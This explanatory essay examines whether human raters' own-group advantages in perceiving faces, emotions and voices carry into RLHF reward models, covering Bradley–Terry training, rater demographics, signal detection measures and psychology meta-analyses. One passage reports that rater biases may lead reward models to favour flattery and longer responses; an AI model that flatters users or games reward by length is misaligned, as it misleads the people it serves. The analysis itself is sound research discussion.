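# Whether Human Raters' Perceptual In-Group Biases Propagate into Reward Models

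## How human ratings become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human ratings to score any output of an AI system. The ratings come from raters, people whom developers pay or ask to judge AI outputs. Developers use the reward model's scores to train a second model, often a chatbot that the public uses. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard late stage in building large language models around 2022.

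Psychologists report that people recognise faces, read emotions and judge voices more accurately when the person perceived belongs to their own group, an effect called the own-group advantage. If raters have this advantage and some groups are rare among them, a reward model could become less accurate about those groups or less favourable to them. Whether it does depends on the steps that turn a rater's perception into a model's score.

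### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a rater reads a user's question and two answers, A and B, and clicks A. The click produces a preference label, a record of which output the rater judged better. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, written for business customers, describes the same record as a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one.

Developers have collected these ratings in different ways. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) compiles their methods from the published documents of six model families. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them, so a rater who misjudges one answer can distort eight labels. In the same year, Anthropic's raters chatted with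 a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. The company discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. For Llama 2, Meta also asked raters how much better the chosen answer was, and used their ratings to push the two answers' scores further apart.

The labels then train the reward model, commonly under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

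P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.73. The training penalty is then −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of these penalties.

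Only the difference between scores enters the formula. If a rater marks down both answers equally, perhaps because both use a voice the rater finds hard to read, the label does not change. A bias affects the reward model only if it favours one answer over the other or makes them harder to tell apart. The formula also has no term for who made the choice. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap in scores is about 1.0, and if 60 do, it is about 0.4. The gap shrinks by the same amount whether the 13 raters who no longer pick A had good reasons or misheard a voice.

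The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in the early systems, proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting version. People need not look at these answers. The reward model extends the raters' judgments to outputs they never saw, along with any errors it has learned.

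Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula with a measure based on the ratio between the probability the language model gives an answer and the probability a frozen earlier copy gives it. Chalkidis found DPO in the documentation for Llama 3 and Qwen 2. Preferences can still be recovered from DPO-trained models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this using the same ratio, and tested these models alongside ordinary reward models.

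### Oversight judgments

Raters also decide whether an output is acceptable. An oversight judgment is a rater's verdict that an output is harmful, false, fake or otherwise unacceptable, when a developer uses the verdict to train or check an AI system. InstructGPT's raters marked each answer for harmful advice, denigration of a protected class, and sexual or violent content. Chalkidis found no mention of any special use of those marks in training the reward model.

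At Anthropic in 2022, judgments of harm entered the reward model as comparisons. Workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two, and training treated the other as better. Meta collected safety comparisons separately from helpfulness comparisons, and its raters recorded whether one, both or neither of the responses was safe. People can also check a system after release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists manual labelling as one way to detect misuse of a model, slower than automated methods but possibly harder to exploit.

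The verdict on a prompt can depend heavily on which raters are counted. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets. The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They sorted raters by consistency, not group, so the result does not estimate any own-group effect. It does make it hard to assume that the choice of raters stops mattering when a dataset is large.

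### What developers disclose about their raters

The best public figures on raters' demographics are from 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. According to Chalkidis, 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes about half of OpenAI's raters as Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Anthropic's raters that year all lived in the United States. About 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

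Different groups are rare among raters in OpenAI's pool and in Anthropic's. White Americans made up at most 17% of OpenAI's pool and two thirds of Anthropic's. OpenAI also screened applicants partly by how closely they agreed with its researchers about which material was sensitive. This screening could have rejected applicants who noticed things the researchers missed, but nobody has published the figures that would show whether it did.

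Chalkidis found no demographic information about the people who supplied preference labels for later models. Google's first Gemini report says the company paid attention to gender presentation, age and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but not whether these included preference labeling. Mire and colleagues describe "limited visibility" into who annotates most reward datasets.

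Documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly name the type of data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude 4 was trained partly on data from labelling services and paid contractors. A system card clause for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by the policy-cataloguing site ConductAtlas, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as crowd workers' tasks. The clause includes a promise of fair pay and safe workplaces but no description of the workers. Google (2026), in its training-data summary for Gemini, lists "human-preference data" as one ingredient of post-training, without further detail.

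Outside scrutiny does not provide the missing information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The companies averaged 31% on the indicators for data acquisition, with Google at 33%, Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. One indicator directly covers data workers' pay, location and labour protections. None covers their age, gender, ethnicity or native language, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing the demographic make-up of its rater pool.

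Research datasets can be more open. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) documents *Community Alignment*, a dataset that drew on 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The raters were paid between $28 and $90 an hour and instructed to follow their own opinion, not an external rubric. An analyst can use a dataset like this to check whether raters from different countries choose differently, which the developers' published documents don't allow.

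### How AI ratings enter

Developers now use AI-generated labels alongside human ones. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges or rewrites outputs according to written principles, and the results replace many human labels. Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aims at the values in Claude's constitution. Chalkidis reports that the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 acknowledge that most of their training data is model-generated. Some evaluation is now automated too. The safety results from development in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card come from automated tests, not from human evaluation.

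Shah and colleagues describe several ways to combine human and AI ratings. People and AI systems can both rate every item, and the developer combines the results, or a procedure can decide which items go to people and which go to AI systems. An AI system can also show a human rater a critique of the output before the rater decides, though the rater may simply defer to the critique.

Two papers from February 2026 show how much the mix of human and AI feedback can vary. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a model learned to write grading criteria for research reports. When an AI judge alone supplied the training reward, the criteria matched people's preferences between reports about 61% of the time. This rose to close to 65% with a reward based on human preferences, and slightly higher with a blend of human and AI signals. *Alternating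 Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* goes further towards automation. One AI model writes the criteria, another applies them, and together they act as the reward model for a third.

Humans still compare model outputs, but some of that work has moved to specialists. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes freelancers with software engineering backgrounds who spend about an hour per task comparing code from two models and choosing the better one. Face or voice perception seems unlikely to affect that work. AI judges may dilute the perceptual errors of human raters, or repeat them if the judges learned from human ratings.

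### The argument in four premises

The concern about own-group perception can now take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. People perceive and judge members of their own group more accurately than members of other groups.
2. This advantage shows up when people rate material of the kind that AI developers give them.
3. Combining many raters' labels does not remove it.
4. Reward models trained on the combined labels reproduce it.

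The argument also depends on some groups being rare in the rater pool (all the people whose ratings go into one dataset). The 2022 figures support this for two early pools, but it is only a reasonable guess for the pools behind current models.

Premise 1 is a claim about psychology and could be true without affecting AI. Premise 2 seems the most open to objection, because much preference data is text, and a rater comparing two paragraphs about tax law sees no face that they could misread. The premise is more plausible for generated speech, images and video, and for text in which dialect or subject matter signals the target group, meaning the group of the person shown, heard, quoted or spoken about.

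Premise 2 requires evidence of a rater-by-target interaction, meaning that raters' judgements depend on whether they and the target share a group. For example, raters from group X might identify the emotion correctly in 80% of clips of X speakers and 70% of clips of Y speakers, while raters from group Y score 70% and 80%. If Y raters were simply harsher towards everyone, or if all raters found Y speakers harder to read, the difference would have another cause and need another remedy. An interaction in accuracy also doesn't establish one in favourableness, because a rater can be poor at telling items apart without leaning towards either verdict.

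Premise 3 depends on whether raters' errors are independent, because averaging does not remove errors that many raters share. Premise 4 requires a measurement on a trained reward model. A gap between groups would not be enough on its own, because a reward model can do badly on a dialect if its training data contained little of it, even if no rater misperceived anything.

### Rater biases on Google DeepMind's list

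Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, by Shah and colleagues, takes up the wider worry that raters' judgment is fallible and that reward models will learn the faults. It names six documented biases that could influence ratings:

- primacy and recency effects, the extra weight that people give to what comes first or last;
- egocentric bias, the habit of judging from one's own viewpoint;
- self-enhancement bias, a flattering view of oneself;
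- acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree;
- risk aversion;
- myopia, too much weight on the near term.

Shah and colleagues also write that reward models favour longer responses, and that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on the rule that longer is better.

Own-group perception is not on the list. The nearest entry is egocentric bias, which Shah and colleagues suggest may lead raters to endorse responses that match their own beliefs, and so produce reward models that favour flattery. A rater with an own-group advantage may instead have no stake in the content and simply see or hear people from other groups less well. The omission is only weak evidence that the effect is unimportant, since Shah and colleagues warn that their categories may not be exhaustive and expect new biases to matter as rating tasks become harder.

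*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that working conditions can systematically change what raters reward, and that when many raters share the same conditions, their errors may be correlated, which reduces the effective sample size. Shared group membership could have the same effects if premises 1 and 2 hold.

Shah and colleagues mention two general responses to bias, avoiding situations where it is extreme or correcting for it with a model of how people err. Correcting an own-group effect this way would require a record of each rater's group and of the target's group in each item, and no such record is public for current commercial models.

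## Four ways a rater's group can affect a rating

Suppose a company asks raters whether voice clips are recordings of real people or AI-generated fakes. Raters from group X call more clips of Y speakers fake than raters from group Y do. People might call this gap bias, but at least four different things could produce it:

- Lower sensitivity: X raters are worse at telling real Y speakers from fake ones.
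- A shifted criterion: X raters can tell them apart, but they call a Y clip fake on weaker evidence, or all Y clips sound slightly artificial to them.
- Favouring one's own group: X raters hear every clip accurately but give X speakers the benefit of the doubt.
- A different standard: X raters count a heavily edited recording of a real person as fake, and Y raters don't. Either reading of the word is defensible.

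Lower sensitivity to voices is a perceptual effect, and a shifted criterion can be one too. Favouritism and differing standards depend on what raters want or how they understand the question, so a rater with perfect hearing could show both. A clearer definition of "fake" might settle a dispute over standards, but it would not help a rater who can't hear the difference.

### Measuring sensitivity and criterion

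Psychologists separate the first two with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on uncertain evidence. In this example, each clip gives the rater an impression of how artificial it sounds. Fakes sound more artificial on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the rater says "fake" when the impression passes some threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that the rater calls fake. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real clips that the rater calls fake. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

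d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A rater with a higher d′ separates the two kinds of clip better. A rater with a negative c says "fake" readily, and one with a positive c is reluctant to.

In an example with invented figures, a rater has H = 0.80 and F = 0.20 for speakers of their own group, which gives d′ = 1.68 and c = 0. For speakers of the other group, H = 0.75 and F = 0.35, which gives d′ = 1.06 and c = −0.14. The rater is worse at judging the other group's clips and slightly readier to call them fake. Out of 100 real speakers from each group, the rater wrongly rejects 20 from their own group and 35 from the other. If d′ had been lower but c had stayed at 0, the rater would have rejected about 30 from the other group, so most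 of the extra rejections come from lower sensitivity.

The percentage of correct answers mixes the two measures. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier. One is right 84% of the time and the other 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. The second person recognises 98% of the old faces but also says "old" to half of the new ones. Wixted also warns against testing only one kind of item, which he calls a surprisingly common mistake. If a developer played raters only fakes, a rater who called everything fake would get a perfect score.

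In practice, one measure can also change without the other. In *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, participants in a computer task decided whether to shoot armed and unarmed targets. Well-rested participants were more reluctant than sleep-deprived ones to shoot White targets, but no more reluctant to shoot Black targets. The experimenters found no significant effects on d′.

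### What a shift in c leaves open

A shift in c can come from perception as well as attitude, so d′ and c cannot be used to separate the two. Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* by simulating the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which tails on the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. Their simulated observers judged whether lines were long (7 cm) or short (5 cm), calling a line long if it looked longer than 6 cm. The tails changed every line's apparent length by 13%, which shifted c but not d′. The researchers got similar values when they moved the 6 cm cutoff instead of the apparent lengths.

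The same could happen with voices. If every Y speaker sounds a little artificial to X raters, the raters' c for Y clips will shift even though they apply the same threshold to everyone. If only the real Y speakers sound artificial, real and fake clips become harder to tell apart and d′ falls.

Favouritism can shift c as well, since a rater who excuses speakers from the same group needs more evidence before calling them fake. A researcher therefore needs other evidence to explain a shift in c. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* treats such a shift as perceptual because brain recordings showed a matching asymmetry in alpha waves towards the back of the head. For ratings, a simpler test is to play the same recording to different raters and vary what they learn about the speaker's group. If the verdict changes with that information, the sound can't be the reason, which leaves favouritism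 or the raters' expectations.

Unlike raters giving yes-or-no verdicts, people choosing between two items have no criterion to set, Wixted explains, because they pick the one that gives the stronger impression. If both clips come from Y speakers, a shift that affects them equally cancels out, as it does in the Bradley–Terry formula. If one clip has an X speaker and the other a Y speaker, the shift makes the rater less likely to pick the Y speaker. Lower sensitivity still affects the choices when both speakers are from the same group. With the invented figures above, a rater picking the real clip from a pair would be right about 88% of the time for own-group speakers and 77% for other-group speakers. A reward model fitted to those choices would learn a score gap of about 2.0 for own-group speakers and 1.2 for other-group speakers.

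### Why both groups must rate both kinds of material

A main effect of rater group means that one group of raters answers differently across all the material. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) reports one in a set of Wikipedia comments, where native English speakers labelled 16.93% of the comments toxic and non-native speakers labelled 11.80%. A main effect of target group means that all raters respond differently to one group's material, perhaps because the recordings are worse. An own-group advantage is a rater-by-target interaction, which means that it depends on the combination of the rater's group and the target's group.

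To find the interaction, researchers need a crossed design, in which both groups of raters judge both kinds of material. The table gives invented values of d′ for a mutual own-group advantage.

| | Clips of X speakers | Clips of Y speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters from group X | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| Raters from group Y | 1.06 | 1.68 |

The interaction is the difference between the two rows' differences, (1.68 − 1.06) − (1.06 − 1.68) = 1.24. Half of that, 0.62, is the average own-group advantage.

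A researcher who recruits only X raters sees only the top row, where the difference could come from an own-group advantage or from poor recordings of Y speakers. If the recordings were the cause, Y raters would also score 1.68 and 1.06, and the interaction would be zero. A researcher who recruits both groups but plays only X clips sees only the left column, and can't tell whether Y raters have trouble with X voices or were careless with everything.

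Psychologists who study emotion have already debated this problem, which David Matsumoto raised in a commentary on the meta-analysis that first set out the own-group advantage in reading emotions. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* describes a study by Reyes and colleagues in which South Asian and White Canadians both read South Asian expressions more accurately, and the White participants did better overall. Testing only South Asian participants would have suggested an own-group advantage, because they read their own group's expressions more accurately. Using only White expressions would have suggested one too, because White participants read those better than South Asian participants did. The full study did not find a mutual own-group advantage.

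Crossing the groups can also strengthen a positive result. *Own-Race Faces Capture Attention Faster than Other-Race Faces* used few pictures, but both Chinese and Black participants found own-race faces more quickly than other-race faces, so oddities in the pictures are unlikely to explain the difference.

Some studies label faces "own-race" or "other-race" instead of naming the group shown. In *On the Other Side of the Fence*, Asian and European participants had an average c of 0.18 for own-race faces and 0.01 for other-race faces, so they were more reluctant to say they had seen an own-race face before. The paper reports this as a main effect, but it is a rater-by-target interaction, because whether a face is "own-race" depends on who is looking. This result also shows that an interaction can appear in c, where it does not necessarily mean better accuracy.

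Even a full table can be ambiguous if the advantage appears one-sided. Suppose Y raters hear X speakers every day and score 1.30 on both kinds of clip, while X raters still score 1.68 on X clips and 1.06 on Y clips. Perhaps only X raters have an own-group advantage, or perhaps both groups have a smaller one that doesn't show among Y raters because the Y clips are harder for everyone. Telling these apart would require a separate measure of the clips' difficulty. This matters for AI ratings because members of a minority often know the majority's speech well, and the reverse is less common.

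### Three hard cases

Suppose a listener rates a generated helpline voice with an unfamiliar accent as unnatural. To find out why, a developer could mix in recordings of real people with that accent. If the listener can't tell the real voices from the generated ones, the problem is sensitivity. If the listener can tell them apart but rates both low, the criterion has shifted or the listener favours familiar accents. The listener may also take "natural" to mean "what I'd expect to hear on this helpline". A company that serves one region could defend that standard, but it would be a bad one for a voice meant for worldwide use.

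In the second case, a reader hears anger in a message written in a dialect the reader doesn't speak. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* describes a similar proposal about emotional expression in general, that people learn a local "emotion dialect" and read it better in others who share it. An outsider might then hear anger in calm and angry messages alike, which is a shifted criterion, or fail to tell them apart, which is low sensitivity. Whether the outsider's rating is wrong also depends on the question. The same outsider may be wrong about "Is the writer angry?" but right about "Would most readers find this angry?" Raters also respond to what they believe about the writer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that hate-speech labels change when raters learn a writer's probable race or language variety.

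The hardest case is a slur that members of the group it once insulted now use among themselves. An outsider who doesn't know about this usage can't tell a friendly use from a hostile one, and labels a friendly use harmful. Another outsider recognises the use as friendly but still labels it harmful because they think a public chatbot shouldn't produce the word at all. Both labels are the same in the dataset, but the first comes from low sensitivity and the second from a standard that some members of the group share. A member of the group might also excuse real abuse by another member, which would be favouritism.

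### When a rating counts as an error

A researcher can call a rating an error only if they know the right answer from a source other than the ratings. This is easiest with known fakes, because the developer made them. For anger, the researcher can ask the author, although people sometimes hide their anger or fail to notice it. For the slur, the author can report a friendly intention, but that doesn't settle whether the word is acceptable.

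Comparing raters with a majority vote doesn't independently measure their accuracy, because the majority can be wrong. Liu and colleagues had no true labels for their Wikipedia comments, so they estimated each rater's accuracy against the majority of about ten raters per comment. If seven of ten raters share a misreading, this method counts the other three as wrong. Fleisig and colleagues make the same point by separating two meanings of "bias". A rater whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. But if that rater belongs to the affected community and understands the material better, the average may reflect prejudice, which is the ordinary sense of bias.

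Without an independent truth, researchers can't calculate H or F, and therefore can't calculate d′ or c. They can still use a crossed design to see whether the groups' ratings differ and whether the difference depends on the target. They can also give raters the same item twice to check their consistency. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time, so some of any gap between small groups may be noise. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, to catch careless raters without removing minority views. A rater who always mishears an accent will still be consistent, so these checks can support the conclusion that two groups see something differently, but not that one of them is wrong.

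### Disagreement as information

Some researchers, called perspectivists, think that disagreement between raters is information a dataset should keep, and that looking for the error is often the wrong aim. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak and strong versions of this view. Weak perspectivists collect many labels for each item and combine them into one. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training and testing.

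The strong version is most persuasive when limited to evaluative tasks. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) accepts that factual tasks have true answers, but holds that for evaluative ones "the annotation distribution is the phenomenon of interest". If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, the label "offensive" describes that split poorly. Basile and colleagues add that majority voting gives authority to whichever group has the most raters. The smaller group may also know more. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academic raters.

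Basile and colleagues extend the argument to fields that seem objective. They cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which pathologists' agreement on grading reached only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This is a weaker argument for keeping every label, because low agreement shows that grading is difficult but doesn't make each pathologist's grade correct.

The linguist Mathieu Valette replies that perspectivism "mistakes sincerity for truth". A rater can honestly report hearing anger in a message whose author was calm. Valette (2024) also argues in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* that labels can differ because of bad working conditions, since rating is repetitive and poorly paid, and tired people answer inconsistently. Basile and colleagues partly agree. They expect some labels to differ because of error, inattention or negligence, and they list separating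 such labels from real differences of view as an open problem.

Valette's objection is strongest for questions with a true answer. If X raters can't tell real Y speakers from fakes, a developer who preserves their verdicts as a perspective is keeping a mistake. The objection is weaker for the slur, where the disagreement is moral and a majority vote would depend on which raters the company happened to hire. Perspectivism doesn't settle that disagreement either. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without specifying what outcome would be fair. They also warn against predicting a person's view from group membership, because members of a group disagree with one another.

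An own-group advantage is a difference in accuracy, so the best evidence for it will come from tasks with a known answer. For the rest of a dataset, perspectivists need individual labels stored with the rater's group to represent disagreement, and their critics need them to look for errors in it. Neither can do so if a developer keeps only the majority verdict.

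## Own-group advantages in perceiving faces, emotions and voices

Premise 1 is that people perceive their own group more accurately. Psychologists have tested it mostly with tasks that have a known answer. They have studied faces the longest, and they call the own-group advantage there the other-race effect, the cross-race effect or the own-race bias.

### Remembering faces

Most experiments on the effect use an old/new recognition task. Participants study a series of faces, typically for about three seconds each. A few minutes later they see those faces again, mixed with new ones, and say whether each is old or new. Calling an old face old is a hit, and calling a new face old is a false alarm.

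*Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined results from 39 research articles, with nearly 5,000 participants in total. It reported them as an effect size, g, the difference between the average scores for own-race and other-race faces divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Measure | All participants | White participants | Black participants |
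|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| False alarms | −0.39 | −0.62 | −0.15 |
| Sensitivity | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| Criterion | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

People recognised more of the faces they had seen (hits) when the faces were of their own race rather than another, and they mistook fewer new own-race faces for ones they had seen (false alarms). The own-race advantage was larger for false alarms than for hits. *Recognizing Emily and Latisha* reports a wider gap between the two measures among 432 participants who saw White and Black faces, with a standardised effect of 0.68 for false alarms and 0.13 for hits.

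The positive figure for criterion means that people were slightly more reluctant to say they had seen a face before when it was of their own race. They may still have used the same threshold for both groups of faces. Meissner and Brigham describe a computer model of memory in which the threshold stays fixed but the measured criterion shifts because the model stores unfamiliar kinds of face less precisely.

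Two decades later, Lee and Penrod's *Three-level meta-analysis of the other-race bias in facial identification* (2022) found the same pattern in 159 journal articles published between 1969 and 2021, and described the pooled effects as moderate. *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect*, by Töredi, Mansour and colleagues, reports that the meta-analysis drew on 24,937 participants and that the effect was about as large as in 2001. This is strong evidence for premise 1 with respect to face memory.

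The effect varies between groups. Lee and Penrod found a larger effect in White participants than in non-White participants, but when they separated the non-White groups, only the difference between White and Asian participants remained. Asian participants showed no significant effect with Hispanic faces, nor did Hispanic participants with Asian faces. Töredi and colleagues suspect that minority status explains part of this variation, because members of a minority see majority faces constantly and have practical reasons to tell them apart. White people made up 59% of Lee and Penrod's samples, so the average may overstate the effect for other groups.

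The effect also varies within the same person. Meissner and Brigham describe an experiment in which 129 participants took a face test twice, two days apart. Their scores on own-race faces were moderately consistent (a correlation of 0.56), but the gap between their own-race and other-race scores was much less consistent (0.21). A single test would therefore be a poor way to identify raters with a large own-race advantage.

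### Comparing two faces in view

A person rating AI outputs might compare a photograph with an AI-edited version and decide whether the edit still looks like the same person. Raters rarely have to remember a face, so the laboratory equivalent is a matching task, in which participants see two photographs together and say whether they show one person or two.

Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, tested 70 Asian students who had grown up in East Asia and 70 White students who had grown up in Western Europe, all at a British university. Each student judged whether the two faces in a pair showed the same man, with no time limit. There were 90 pairs each of Asian, White and Black faces, and half the pairs in each set showed the same man twice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Asian and White faces, averaged over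 same-person and different-person pairs.

| | Asian faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|
| Asian students | 71.5 | 72 |
| White students | 60.5 | 76.5 |

The average own-group advantage in this table is about 8 percentage points. Asian students did equally well on both sets because the Asian pairs were harder, which hid their advantage. Averaged over both groups of students, scores were about 8 points lower on the Asian pairs than on the White pairs. An experiment with only Asian students would therefore not have shown the effect. Wang and colleagues found a significant interaction in d′ too.

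The students' readiness to answer "same" hardly varied, with both groups giving that answer to about 46 or 47% of the Asian and White pairs. The other-race effect in this task was therefore a loss of sensitivity. If the same effect applied to the edited photograph, a rater would both reject more good likenesses of people from another group and accept more bad ones.

### Race and familiarity

The other-race effect is small next to the effect of knowing the person. Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (2021), in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, tested both in the same old/new recognition task. Black and White students in Britain studied 64 faces, half of them celebrities, and then tried to pick them out from 128. When the same photographs appeared in both phases, familiarity explained 33% of the variation in recognition accuracy (d′) and race explained 3%. When the second phase used new photographs of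 the same people, which is closer to recognising someone in everyday life, the figures were 60% and 2%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast between familiarity and race, because explained variation grows with the square of a difference. In the first experiment, average d′ was 3.00 for familiar faces and 2.06 for unfamiliar ones, a gap of 0.94. The gap between own-race and other-race faces was 0.26, so the familiarity gap was about 3.6 times as large. The race gap in accuracy was 3 percentage points with repeated photographs and 4 points with new ones.

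Meissner and Brigham's figure of 15% for the variation explained by race is much higher than Zhou and colleagues' 2 or 3%. The two figures are hard to compare because Zhou and colleagues deliberately added a large source of variation by mixing celebrities with strangers.

Familiarity raised accuracy but did not remove the own-race advantage. The race gap in d′ was 0.26 for celebrities and 0.27 for strangers in the first experiment, and it was no smaller for celebrities in the second. Raters may know the politician in a deepfake, but much generated material shows invented faces, so familiarity can't help with it.

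The students also overestimated how much race affects other people's accuracy. In the first experiment, they guessed that 79% of participants of the same race as a face would answer correctly, against 65% of participants of a different race. The true figures were 88% and 84%. People who find the argument about reward models intuitively convincing may be making a similar mistake.

### Reading emotions in faces

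The evidence about emotions is more disputed. Elfenbein and Ambady's *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002) is a meta-analysis of 97 studies in which people identified emotions from photographs, recordings or video. People everywhere did better than chance with other cultures' expressions, but were more accurate when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. The difference averaged 9.3 percentage points and was smaller between groups with more exposure to each other, such as those living in the same country.

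Elfenbein and Ambady also found that majority-group members judged minority-group members less accurately than minority-group members judged them. If raters show the same asymmetry, a mostly majority rater pool will misread minorities more often than a mostly minority pool will misread the majority, so a developer could not assume that errors in the two directions balance out.

Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage*, objected that most of the evidence could not support the conclusion because only 21 of the 97 studies had a crossed design. When Matsumoto averaged only those studies, the estimated advantage fell to 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 9). Matsumoto called the effect negligible, but the interval is too wide to establish that, since it includes zero and comes close to the original estimate.

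Matsumoto also wanted the two groups' expressions to be physically equivalent. If Japanese and American faces use different muscles to show anger, a difference in accuracy might come from the pictures. To avoid this, Matsumoto and Paul Ekman had taken about 5,000 photographs and selected 56, half of Japanese people and half of Caucasians, in which every example of an emotion used the same muscles at the same intensity.

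American and Japanese judges showed no own-group advantage with these pictures. For anger, 89% of American and 75% of Japanese judges chose the intended emotion for Caucasian faces, compared with 85% and 61% for Japanese faces. The gap between the two groups grew from 14 points on Caucasian faces to 24 on Japanese faces, whereas an own-group advantage should have narrowed it.

Elfenbein and Ambady replied that Matsumoto's recalculation contained a serious flaw and that correcting it restored the original result. They also rejected the demand for identical expressions because they considered subtle cultural differences in expression central to the phenomenon. Matsumoto had acknowledged in a footnote that using matched pictures might artificially remove such differences.

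Later work supports Elfenbein and Ambady on this point. Disa Sauter's *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* describes a study in which people in Canada and Gabon tried to show emotions to a friend. The two groups mostly moved the same muscles, with small but consistent differences. Viewers from both countries read their own group's expressions more accurately. This advantage was larger for emotions that the two groups expressed more differently, and it disappeared when the expressions looked identical.

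Matsumoto's results are therefore compatible with the Canada–Gabon study, because an own-group advantage can depend on differences between expressions and vanish when an experimenter removes them. Unmatched expressions are usually the relevant ones for AI ratings, since recordings of real people have not been selected the way Matsumoto's expressions were.

Sharing a race is not enough to produce the advantage among people who share a culture. Reyes, Segal and Moulson (2018), in *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization on adults' recognition*, tested this with the South Asian and White Canadians mentioned earlier. Everyone they tested or photographed had been born and raised in Canada. Participants saw 140 photographs one at a time, each shown until they chose one of seven labels. They were no more accurate with people of their own race, and they made the same kinds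 of mistakes with both races.

Reyes and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which European Americans and Asian Americans were each better at reading spontaneous expressions from their own group. This may be because spontaneous expressions preserve differences that posed ones lose, or because small cultural differences persist between groups that grow up in the same country.

### Hearing emotions in voices

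The results for voices were the hardest for Matsumoto to explain. In the four crossed studies with the strongest own-group advantage, participants heard voices, alone or with video. Matsumoto suggested that an advantage might appear when a signal is moderately clear, because people may then rely on what they have learned in their own culture. Group membership would make no difference when a signal is so clear that everyone recognises it or so unclear that nobody does.

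*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) later combined 37 studies of tone of voice and wordless sounds such as laughs, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised many emotions across cultures better than chance, but they were more accurate within their own culture. This advantage grew with the distance between the two cultures, as measured by a standard set of scores for national values.

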